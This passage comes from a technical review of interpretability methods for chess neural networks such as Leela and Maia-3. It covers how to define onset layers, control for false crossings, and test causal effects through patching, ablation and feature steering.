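Ordering BERT's linguistic tasks by expected layer gives a sensible sequence, from identifying parts of speech to working out which words refer to the same thing. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 0 to 6 of the 24-layer version, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to shortcuts that suffice for easy examples. Another reasonable measure of the same network and tasks pointed to deeper layers. When they let a probe mix all the layers using learned weights, the weights were largest in layers 8 to 19.

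de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, looked more closely at parts of speech, in Dutch, and found that even this one task drew on information from different parts of the network. They suggest combining layers instead of selecting the best one. For a concept like mate, which involves an attacker, a king and several escape squares, a single onset layer may be a similar simplification.

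### First crossing or lasting crossing

With the logit lens, the most natural threshold is rank, so the onset is the first layer at which the mating move ranks first. This requires no numerical cutoff, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the ranking. But a tiny difference between two moves can decide which one ranks first, and a move can reach first place, lose it and regain it in later layers.

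Sandmann and colleagues therefore plot separate curves for the share of puzzles that each layer solves, the share solved at that layer or any earlier reading, and the share solved for the first time at that layer. At the output, the second curve is well above the first because some puzzles are solved at an earlier reading but not at the output. But the second curve can never fall, so it also accumulates chance successes. If 16 readings each ranked 36 legal moves at random, the correct first move would be on top at least once in 36 percent of positions. The real readings are far from random, but a single early appearance at the top is still weak evidence.

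A stricter rule requires the answer to last until the output. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, call the result the prediction depth. They worked with networks that classify images. At each layer they looked up the 30 training images with the most similar activations and took the most common class among them as that layer's prediction $\hat y_k(x)$. The prediction depth of image $x$ is the first layer from which all these predictions match the network's final answer:

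$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : \hat y_k(x) = \hat y_{\text{out}}(x)\ \text{for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

Mislabelled and confusing images had larger prediction depths than clear ones, and answers that settled in early layers were more often correct. Prediction depths were also consistent between networks trained from different random starts. Baldock and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour method partly because linear probes were too powerful. In one network, a linear probe could separate all the training images by class after the first convolution.

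In chess, the lens's top move can take the place of the predicted class, so the prediction depth is the layer after which the top move no longer changes. This layer can be far from the one where a tactic first becomes readable. Prediction depth is based on the network's final answer, even when that answer is wrong. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true label instead, but that would have required a separate rule for images the network gets wrong. Forgotten puzzles are the chess equivalent of those images, because the correct move never lasts to the output.

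### One mate in two under eleven rules

In the puzzle with the Lichess identifier 00aD1, Black has 36 legal moves and a mate in two. The queen takes on b1 with check and gives itself up, White recaptures, and a rook mates on a1. The lens gives the following probabilities in percent:

| Read after | Queen takes b1 (mates) | Queen takes b2 | Knight takes b2 | Pawn to b5 | Top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
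| Input | 1.8 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | Knight to d2 (56.6) |
| Layer 0 | 62.9 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 1 | 47.5 | 23.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 2 | 29.8 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 0.0 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 3 | 23.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 0.4 | Knight takes b2 |
| Layer 4 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 35.6 | 0.1 | Knight takes b2 |
| Layer 5 | 27.9 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 2.6 | Knight takes b2 |
| Layer 6 | 27.4 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 12.8 | Knight takes b2 |
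| Layer 7 | 25.3 | 10.8 | 31.1 | 16.9 | Knight takes b2 |
| Layer 8 | 27.7 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 26.6 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 9 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 17.0 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 10 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 12.5 | 25.5 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 11 | 40.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 35.8 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 12 | 41.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 33.6 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 13 | 57.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.9 | Queen takes b1 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 36.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 36.1 | Pawn to b5 |

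Applied to these numbers, the rules give very different onsets:

| Rule | Onset layer |
|---|---|
| Probability first reaches 50 percent | 0 |
| Probability of at least 50 percent at two successive layers | none |
| Probability reaches 25 percent and stays there to the output | 10 |
| Mating move first ranks highest | 0 |
| Start of its longest run at the top | 8 |
| Mating move ranks highest from there to the output | none |
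| At least ten times as probable as queen takes b2 | 11 |
| 90 percent of the gain over the input | 0 |
| Steepest rise in probability | 0 |
| Expected layer, from the lens probabilities | 0.5 |
| Prediction depth, for the network's own choice of pawn to b5 | 14 |

Layer 0 is the most common answer but the least believable. Black has four captures in this position, the three in the table and rook takes b2. Together they have 92 percent of the probability after layer 0 and 98 percent after layer 2. Here too, the early layers seem to favour captures, and the mating move happens to be one. By layer 4, the mating move has fallen to fourth place, behind the other three captures.

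Queen takes b2 is a useful control because it is also a capture with check by the same queen, but it loses. The lens barely separates the two queen captures after layers 2 to 4. From layer 5 on, the ratio between them grows, reaching 12 to 1 after layer 11 and 116 to 1 after layer 12.

This is the best evidence in the table that the network treats the sound sacrifice differently from the unsound one. It does not show that the network has found the mate. All three captures on b2 drop below 1 percent at layer 12, so the ratio could have grown because the network rejected those captures rather than because it recognised what follows the capture on b1.

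The expected layer is 0.5 because the formula is applied to a curve that rises and falls, and each fall counts as a negative contribution. This rarely happens with Tenney and colleagues' probes because each probe has access to everything the previous one had. Starting the calculation from layer 0 instead of the input gives −0.6, which doesn't correspond to any layer.

The "none" results for the rank and 50 percent rules are also somewhat suspect. In the output, the pawn move leads the mating move by 36.12 to 35.99 percent, a difference in logits of less than 0.004. If the order were reversed, the mating move would have ranked first from layer 8 to the output, and the rank rule would have given layer 8. The larger change is the mating move's drop from 57 to 36 percent at the last layer, part of a late shift that Sandmann and colleagues attribute to a learned preference for safe play.

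Changing the threshold shows how sensitive each rule is:

| Threshold | First crossing | Crossing that lasts to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 |
| 35% | 0 | 11 |
| 40% | 0 | none |
| 60% | 0 | none |

The first crossing stays at the same layer for thresholds from 15 to 60 percent, yet it most likely reflects a preference for captures. A stable onset therefore doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing. The lasting crossing is unaffected by the early peak, but it moves through much of the network as the threshold rises.

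It also matters whether a researcher checks the stability of the onset layer itself or of a result that depends on it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses an onset layer as one input to a detector of harmful prompts for language models, and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training scores. Lowering it to the 70th percentile reduced the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.9 points. This shows that the detector's accuracy is robust, but the onset layer could still have moved considerably, and the paper notes that low thresholds tend to trigger too early.

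### False crossings

Each additional layer is another chance for noise to pass the threshold. If Litman's 18 readings for each fork were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false crossing, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60.$$

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to a residual stream that it largely shares with its neighbours, so their errors tend to coincide. The chance of at least one false crossing is therefore below 60 percent, but a false crossing is more likely to last for several layers.

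The second effect undermines the common safeguard of requiring several crossings in a row. If errors were independent across layers, the chance that three particular neighbouring layers all cross by accident would be $0.05^3$, or about 1 in 8,000, but it would be 1 in 20 if their errors were identical.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested the safeguard on artificial data with 65 layers, where they had inserted a signal from layer 20 onward. With a weak signal and strongly correlated layers, the three-in-a-row rule put the onset at layer 1, 19 layers too early, while requiring five in a row gave the correct layer. With independent layers, the three-in-a-row rule was two layers late.

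They also describe how to measure the error rate on real data. Adapted to a probe for mate, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the mate labels among positions with the same pieces on the board, and retrain the probe for every layer on the shuffled labels. Use the same shuffle at every layer, so that the resulting curve keeps the correlation between layers.
2. Repeat this with 100 different shuffles.
3. At each layer, take the 96th of the 100 scores in ascending order as the threshold. Chance alone then exceeds it about 5 percent of the time.
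4. Compare each shuffled curve with thresholds computed from the other 99, and count how often the complete rule reports an onset.

On the protein data, the five-in-a-row rule gave an onset for 4 to 7 percent of the shuffled curves, close to the intended 5 percent, while the three-in-a-row rule gave one for 12 to 17 percent.

The requirement of a five-layer run does not carry over to chess. In T82, which has 15 layers, such a run can start no later than layer 10. In the smallest Maia-3, which has eight, it can start no later than layer 3, so the rule would miss a fork that becomes readable at layer 5. A chess study has to repeat the calibration for its own network and may have to accept a shorter run with a higher threshold.

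A threshold based on shuffled labels only rules out results due to chance. A probe that detects check rather than checkmate will still pass it easily, so the matched controls are also needed.

### Average curves and individual positions

Averaging the scores over many positions reduces noise, but the onset of the average curve may not match the onset in any individual position. Suppose the probability of the mating move jumps from 0 to 80 percent at layer 3 in half of the positions and at layer 11 in the other half. The average is then 40 percent from layer 3 to layer 10 and 80 percent afterwards. A threshold of 30 percent gives layer 3, and a threshold of 50 percent gives layer 11. The expected layer is 7, although the probability doesn't change at that layer in any position.

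Ghosh and colleagues' results for mathematical questions show this pattern. The mean onset across 13 combinations of model and question set was at 28 percent of the network's depth. Five onsets were at 5 percent, one was at 15 percent, and the other seven were between 30 and 60 percent.

On average, BERT identifies names before their roles in a sentence, but single cases can reverse this order. Tenney and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a baseball player "smoked Toronto". BERT's early layers label Toronto as a city. The network then identifies Toronto as what the player "smoked", and uses that role to correct the label to an organisation, the sports team.

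For these reasons, it is better to compute an onset for each position and report the distribution, as Litman did with the 500 forks. Positions without an onset should be counted separately. If 60 of 100 mates have an onset at layer 12 and the other 40 have none, a mean onset of 12 describes only the 60. Leaving out the 40 would also distort comparisons. A lower threshold might add many difficult mates that become readable late, which could raise the mean onset even though the rule is more lenient.

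A probe's accuracy is measured over a set of positions, so it can't be used to find the first layer at which the probe detects a concept on a single board. Researchers can instead use the probability the probe assigns to the correct label on each test position. They can also split the test set into groups, for example by the length of the mate, and find the first layer for each group.

### What to report

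Researchers should fix the rule before looking at the curves, because choosing it afterwards would let them support almost any layer in the puzzle above. Ghosh and colleagues show how to handle a first plan that turns out to be too coarse. They preregistered a test with five depths, and the onset came 13.6 percentage points of depth later for reasoning than for factual questions. But the onsets could take only three values in practice, and a stricter statistical test gave a borderline result ($p = 0.052$). They then tested 21 depths with the two-in-a-row rule and found a clearer difference of 21.3 points ($p = 0.004$). They label this second analysis a follow-up throughout, because they designed it after seeing the first results.

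Any report of an onset layer should include a plot of the full curve and its control curve, so readers can see whether the score rises suddenly or gradually, whether it falls again, and how much of it the raw board already explains. For chess, the threshold should apply to log-odds or to a difference between two moves on the same board, never to a raw logit.

The onset also needs a 95 percent confidence interval. A researcher can draw whole games at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recompute the onset, and repeat this a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the recomputed onsets.

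Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found that the interval can show problems that the onset alone does not. In one artificial test with a strong signal, the three-in-a-row rule gave the right layer, but the interval covered 21 of the 65 layers. They recommend treating an onset with such a wide interval as unresolved.

Finally, the results should include the onset at a range of thresholds, as in the table for the queen sacrifice. If a mate is readable from layer 6 or 7 at every reasonable threshold and the control stays low, "around layer 6" is a fair description. If the onset moves from layer 5 to layer 11 as the threshold rises from 20 to 35 percent, it is better to report the curve than a single layer.

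## Testing whether the located layer affects the move

A network may represent a concept from its onset layer onward and still make no use of it when it chooses a move.

Suppose a probe reads mate from the activations of layer 6 along a direction $w$. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $w$ to the activations changes the log-odds of the mating move by about $\varepsilon\, g \cdot w$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activations. Fitting the probe uses the activations and the mate labels but not $g$, so the probe can be perfectly accurate even when $g \cdot w$ is zero and the choice of move does not depend on what the probe reads.

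A linear probe can detect mate in a layer even when that information doesn't affect the move. The network may use the information for a different output, since T82's value head reads the same final activations as its policy head. The information may also be a by-product of tracking which squares around the king are under attack, which gives the probe most of what it needs to detect mate even if no later layer combines those facts. Or it may never reach the two squares that determine the move's logit. At a low rating setting, Maia-3 could also represent a mate and still correctly predict that the player will make a different move.

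To find out whether a layer matters, a researcher has to change its activations and see what happens to the move.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations from one position with those from another. The clean position can be the board from the earlier example, where Black mates by moving a knight from e4 to f2. The altered position can be the same board without White's g2 pawn, so that the knight move still forks king and queen but the king can escape.

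1. Run the network on the altered position and store its activations.
2. Run it on the clean position and record the log-odds of knight to f2.
3. Run it on the clean position again, but overwrite one component with its stored value, such as the residual stream at g2 after layer 4. Let all later steps run normally.
4. Measure how far the log-odds have fallen.
5. Repeat for every layer and square.

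If the move has a probability of 80 percent on the clean board and the patch lowers its log-odds by 2, then

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad 1.39 - 2 = -0.61, \qquad p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.61}} \approx 0.35.$$

Reducing a move's log-odds by 2 (natural log) lowers its probability from 80 to 35 percent, so another move may become the most likely. The same reduction only lowers a probability of 99.5 percent to 96.4 percent, so a large change in log-odds doesn't necessarily change which move the network chooses.

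The patch has to cover less than the whole board. Later layers receive only the activations of the 64 squares, so overwriting all of them at any layer would reproduce the altered board's logits. Researchers usually patch the residual stream at single squares first, then single attention heads or feed-forward outputs. Jenner and colleagues patch from an altered puzzle into the original, as in the steps above, mainly to study the squares of future moves.

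*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls patching from the altered position into the clean one "noising" and the reverse "denoising". Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether restoring it is sufficient.

Noising and denoising can give different answers. Mate requires both an attack on the king and the lack of an escape. If two heads each carry one of these facts, and neither fact holds on the altered board, noising either head should weaken the mating move, while denoising only one does nothing to restore it. If both heads carry the same fact instead, noising one has no effect because the other still supplies it, but denoising either one restores the move.

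Denoising also doesn't reliably show where the network computes something. If restoring the clean activation of a layer 9 component brings back the mating move, any of layers 0 to 8 may have computed the relevant information, because they were also clean when the network produced that activation.

### Choosing the altered position

A patch has an effect only if the component's activations differ between the two boards. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original locates where it handles the language.

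For the knight move to f2, different edits test different things:

| Change to the board | What differs between the two runs |
|---|---|
| Remove White's g2 pawn | Whether the king can escape; the check and the fork remain |
| Remove White's queen | The attack on the queen; the mate remains |
| Move White's king to a2 | The check and the mate |
| Move White's bishop from b2 to e1 | Whether White can capture the knight, and so both the mate and the quality of the move |
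| Remove White's a3 pawn | Nothing that affects the mate |

The first edit barely changes the activations of a head that carries information about the attack on h1, so patching that head has almost no effect, even though the mate depends on the attack. The last edit serves as a baseline because any effect it produces must come from something other than mate.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of altering the input and measuring the output can lead to different interpretations of the same model.

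### Ablation

Ablation does not require a second position. Zero ablation sets a component's contribution to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many positions. Both remove all the component's information about the particular board, so a drop in the move's log-odds does not show which part mattered.

Zero can also be an abnormal value. Suppose a component's output always lies between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10, and a later layer subtracts 10 to get a signal between −1 and 1. Zeroing the component changes this signal to −10, and the move may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation would set the signal to 0. In T82, zeroing a large contribution also rescales the square's remaining activations, because the network normalises after every step.

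Activations from a real position usually stay closer to the normal range. But a patched run mixes two boards, so it can still produce combinations that no single board would, such as an empty g2 next to a king whose activations reflect a pawn on that square.

Ablation can also underestimate a component's effect, because other components may compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which the other components made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 3 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.9.

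### The knight head in Maia-3

Litman's work on knight forks shows how attention patterns and ablation can both mislead. In Maia-3, each attention weight depends on a content term, computed from the activations of the two squares, and on a bias from the Geometric Attention Bias (GAB) module. GAB forms this bias by mixing learned templates, each with one entry for every pair of squares.

The logits of most knight forks rise after the attention step of layer 5, so Litman examined that layer's eight heads. In the position with the mate on f2, 23.8 percent of head 5's attention from the knight's square, e4, goes to the landing square, f2. An even split over the 64 squares would be 1.6 percent. In the layer's other heads, much less of the attention from e4 goes to f2.

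This reading is only correlational. The weight measures how much of the mixture arriving at e4 comes from f2, but not what information arrives or whether any later step uses it.

The comparison with 1.6 percent also overstates the link to forks. The template in head 5 favours squares a knight's jump away. A knight on e4 can jump to eight squares, so a head that split its attention evenly among them would give f2 12.5 percent, whether or not there was a fork. The observed weight is about twice that. The attacked king and queen are also a knight's jump from f2, as in any knight fork, so the template connects f2 to them as well.

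Measurements by Monroe and colleagues also suggest that the template tracks the geometry of knight moves. They compared the attention patterns that each head of Maia-3 produced for the same square across 30,000 positions. The average correlation between positions was 0.77 for the GAB patterns and 0.23 for the content term. A knight-shaped bias would therefore probably persist on many boards without a fork.

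To test whether head 5 affects the move, Litman set its output to zero and reran the network on 100 forks. The fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average, while zeroing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.14. If the other moves' logits stay the same, the drop from zeroing head 5 divides the odds of the fork by about 19. The fork was no longer the network's top move in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head in the layer was zeroed. The other heads serve as a rough control for the damage that zeroing any head does, so head 5 matters to these moves.

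*Fork around and find out part 3* then applied the same ablation to other moves:

| Move | Average change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that creates a threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that creates a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |
| Knight attack on a queen that achieves nothing | +0.56 |

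A positive number means the head normally lowers the move's logit. The first ablation was good evidence that the head mattered for knight forks, but only the comparison with other moves could rule out that it detected forks in general.

It also did not test the knight-shaped template separately, because zeroing the head removes the content term too. A template's shape does not always indicate its function. The post mentions a bishop-shaped template that had no relation to where bishop moves became readable.

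### Splitting layers into features

A single head can do several jobs, so researchers also try to split a layer's computation into smaller parts that each do one. Lin and colleagues do this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) for BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers, 32 heads per layer and 1,024 numbers per square. BT4 is larger than T82. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), every dimension that Monroe and colleagues report for the 191-million-parameter Leela network they tested is the same in BT4.

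For the feed-forward steps, Lin and colleagues use transcoders. A transcoder takes the step's input $x$ on one square and learns to reproduce its output:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D\, z + b_D$$

The list $z$ has 16,384 entries, called features. On each square, the 30 largest keep their values and the rest become zero. Each active feature adds its own column of $W_D$ to the output, so a researcher can study or change one feature at a time.

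For attention, they replace the 32 heads with 16,384 much smaller ones, again with 30 active per square. Each of these sparse attention features carries a single number from square to square:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $w_V$ selects the information the feature reads from square $j$. The terms of the sum show which squares the information came from.

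The replacements explain more than 60 percent of the variance in each step's output, with lower figures for attention in the middle layers, so a feature-based account may leave out part of the computation.

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues look at the squares where it is most active and write a rule for when it should be active. They then compare the rule with the feature's activity on other positions. To test its influence, they steer it by changing the residual stream to

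$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, a\, d,$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation and $d$ is the direction it adds to the stream. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution, and $\alpha = -2$ replaces it with its opposite. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the change in a move's probability measures the effect.

### Features with "checkmate" in their labels

Two transcoder features bear directly on where BT4 represents mate:

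| Layer | Label | Rule used to check it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkmate threats by the opponent's queen | The square is the target of a mate in one by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 13 | Checkmate target for one's own queen or rook | One's own queen or rook can give check from the square | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The layer 1 rule does test for mate. Very few squares on an ordinary board are the target of a mate in one, so a precision of 67 percent is far above chance and good evidence that the feature is related to mate threats.

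The layer 13 rule tests only for check, so it cannot confirm the label. Nearly every mating square for a queen or rook is also a checking square, so the feature's precision for mate can hardly exceed 64.5 percent and may be much lower. The high recall also suggests that the feature represents checks in general. It is active on three quarters of all checking squares, and since most checks aren't mate, many of those squares must give check without mate. The feature is therefore weak evidence that mate has its own representation in layer 13.

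The layer 1 feature has low recall, which limits its use for estimating an onset layer. For every 1,000 squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate, it would be active on about 100 of them, and on about 49 squares where there is no such threat. If the network splits the concept among several narrower features, as Lin and colleagues suggest, the other 900 threats might activate different features in layer 1. The network also might not represent them until much later. The feature is therefore evidence that some queen mate threats are readable by layer 1, but not that mate threats in general first appear there. To estimate an onset for the whole concept, a researcher would have to combine all the relevant features in each layer, which is close to what a probe does.

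### A mate in one that BT4 ranks second

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White's queen on h3 can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 (Qxh7), supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7 because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.8 percent, below the pawn capture fxg7 at 35.8 percent and just above Qxd7 at 26.1 percent. Such failures are rare, as BT4 solved 99.6 percent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

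Lin and colleagues changed individual features and measured the probability of Qxh7:

| Intervention | Probability of Qxh7 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | |
| Block what three bishop features carry from d3 to h7 | 23.4% | −0.28 |
| Steer those three features with $\alpha = -2$ | 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Copy the "covered by the enemy rook" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% | −1.37 |
| Set the "own pawn" feature on g2 to zero | 90.6% | +3.17 |
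| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% | +3.31 |

Copying the rook feature is the most convincing of these tests, because it confirms a specific prediction that the mate will look worse if h7 seems defended. The evidence for the bishop is weaker. Blocking its information directly has a small effect, and the effect is large only when the features take the opposite of their normal values. Lin and colleagues suggest that several layers carry the same information, so removing any one copy does little.

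They trace BT4's hesitation to White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate but protects the queen on h3 and shelters White's king. They conclude that the network overvalues this security and so becomes less sensitive to an immediate win. As evidence, they report that zeroing the pawn feature reduces the activation of a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37 percent.

However, the intermediate features account for little of the effect. Steering the queen-exchange feature with $\alpha = -2$ raises the probability of Qxh7 by 3.6 percentage points, while zeroing the pawn feature raises it by about 62. In a similar test, steering the feature for the threat to White's king lowers the probability of fxg7 by 3.2 points, while zeroing the pawn feature lowers it by about 35.

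The pawn feature is active on every square with one of the player's own pawns, so zeroing it on g2 is much like hiding the pawn from the network. As expected, this has nearly the same effect as removing the pawn, and it doesn't show how the pawn influences the move. A simpler explanation is that the alternatives get worse. Without the pawn, the queen on h3 loses its protection, so a move like fxg7 that leaves it there may be a mistake. BT4 would then favour the mate without recognising it any better. Later work on steering Leela away from safe play tests a related idea on many positions.

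Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of a position's top two moves. The average overlap was 7 percent of the combined set, or about 13 shared features. They describe this small overlap as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. A network that scored each move by pattern recognition could produce the same result, because the policy head computes each move's logit from its start and destination squares. The influential features become more concentrated on those two squares in deeper layers, so patching other squares late in the network should have little effect even if those other squares mattered earlier.

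### Placebo directions

A steering effect is stronger evidence if steering by the same amount in an unrelated direction has less effect. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* applied this check to the same kind of 270-million-parameter chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues probed. The concept was the absolute pin, in which a piece can't legally move because moving would expose its own king to attack.

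A linear probe detected pins much better than control probes that used the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. Changing the activations along the pin direction also changed the network's evaluation of positions. But a placebo direction, for a king merely in line with a bishop, rook or queen, had a larger effect at the same strength, although it was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction. The recommended move rarely changed. Patching had its largest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate, both in this network and in a smaller version of it.

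One way in which a direction can have an effect without carrying information that the network uses appears in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose one activation, $u$, is 1 when there is a pin and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read another activation, $v$, which is 0 on both boards. If a researcher copies the component along the direction $(1, 1)$ from the board with the pin to the other board, then

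$$(u, v) = (0, 0) \quad \text{becomes} \quad (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

The output changes because $v$ is now 0.5, although $v$ never carried any information about the pin.

### Tactical features in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues' transcoder for Maia-3 has not yet undergone causal tests of this kind. They trained it on the feed-forward steps of layers 3 and 4 of an earlier version of the model. It is a cross-layer transcoder, so a feature computed in layer 3 can contribute to the output of both layers.

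They annotated a sample of its 8,192 features, taking the first features in each layer, up to number 20. The annotations include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a square from which a knight can give check, and an enemy king in danger of mate on the back row. None of them describes a fork. This is only weak evidence against their report of many fork features, because if 1 percent of the features represented forks, a sample of 40 would include none about two-thirds of the time.

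The annotations are based on the positions where each feature was most active, without the rule-based checks that Lin and colleagues used. They also can't show which layer a concept first appears in, because the transcoder covers only two of the eight layers. A researcher could test whether the back-row feature affects play by setting it to zero in positions with and without a back-row mate, then comparing the change in the mating move's log-odds with the change caused by removing an unrelated feature of similar strength.

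## Tracing future moves inside Leela

Researchers can also use patching, ablation and probes to look for representations of future moves. If a puzzle's solution is a sacrifice followed by mate, a network that looks ahead should represent the mating move before the sacrifice is played. Damaging that representation should make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues tested both predictions on T82, and later work on look-ahead in chess networks builds on their experiments.

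### Puzzles that a weaker network misses

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. Pattern recognition is enough to solve many of these. To remove the easy ones they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, less than half a percent of T82's. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

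- Little Demon 2 gives no more than 10 percent probability to any of the solving player's moves.
- T82 gives at least 50 percent to every one of them.
- Little Demon 2 gives at least 50 percent to the opponent's reply, so the line is predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent. The condition on T82 is there because the experiments look for one particular line of play. If T82 fails a puzzle, it may still be looking ahead along one of many wrong lines, and a researcher would not know which one to look for. (Cruz, who reuses the set, gives the thresholds for the weak network as 5 and 70 percent instead of 10 and 50, so anyone repeating the work should check the published code.)

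The first condition applies to the 3rd move as well as the 1st. Little Demon 2 misses the 3rd move even when given the position after the first two, so a very simple heuristic would not suggest the 3rd moves in this set.

The filter also increases the share of puzzles with sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the player has just sacrificed. The figure for the unfiltered puzzles is 47 percent.

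In the study's main example, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture it on g6 with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving mate.

### The landing square of the 3rd move

Patching needs a second board on which the knight move is no longer good. Jenner and colleagues wrote a program that generates a few hundred small changes to each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It keeps a change if T82's probability for the original best move falls below 10 percent while Little Demon 2's log-odds for the same move fall by no more than 0.2. It also discards boards that have become clearly better for the player to move, since a new, stronger move would explain T82's change of move. From the remaining boards, it picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's policy least, so that the difference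 between the two boards greatly affects T82's choice but has very little effect on the weak network's.

In the example, the change is on h6. The rook can mate from h4 only if h6 is empty, so the altered board must have a piece or pawn there to block the check.

They then patched the activations of one square at a time, at every layer, from the altered board into the original. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect on the log-odds of the knight move, as expected, because the two inputs differ only at that square. In the late layers, g6 has the largest effect, also as expected, because the policy head computes the move's logit from the knight's starting square and g6. In the middle layers, h4 has the largest effect, which the architecture does not require. That square is empty on both boards, so its activations can differ only because attention has brought in information about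 h6.

The averages over the whole set show the same order. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the 3rd move lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. Those maxima average 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. The comparison is strict because it sets a square chosen in advance against whichever of the 61 others has the largest effect.

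The squares where pieces start had little effect. The landing square of the opponent's reply also had little effect in puzzles where it differs from that of the 1st move. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much processing. Or removing the opponent's best reply from the calculation may not weaken the case for the 1st move, which looks at least as good against a worse reply.

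Measuring the value head's log-odds of a win, instead of the log-odds of the move, gave similar results. The information at h4 therefore also affects T82's estimate of who is winning.

### Attention heads that link the moves

Information at h4 can change the knight move's logit only if attention carries it to g6 or to the knight's starting square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

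The relevant one of the head's 4,096 attention weights is $a_{g6,h4}$, which sets how much g6 receives from h4. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the weight from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's is the largest of the 4,096. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so this is a strikingly large effect for a single one.

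The timing also fits, since the 3rd move's landing square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's landing square dominates after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

L12H12 is only part of the explanation, however. In most puzzles, removing the single weight has an effect of less than 1.5. In the 17 percent of puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, the result is reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing this one. The head seems to matter mainly in positions where the opponent captures on the square of the 1st move.

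Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that work in the other direction, from a future move to its consequences. They inspected attention patterns and identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They call these piece-movement heads. If T82 computes what a rook would do on h4, the rook heads are a natural place for that computation.

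To test this, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the 3rd move's landing square. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still process the 3rd move itself. In the example, that would mean zeroing all weights out of h4 in the 29 rook heads except those to d4. The experiment used only puzzles with more than three moves, which leave something to calculate after the 3rd.

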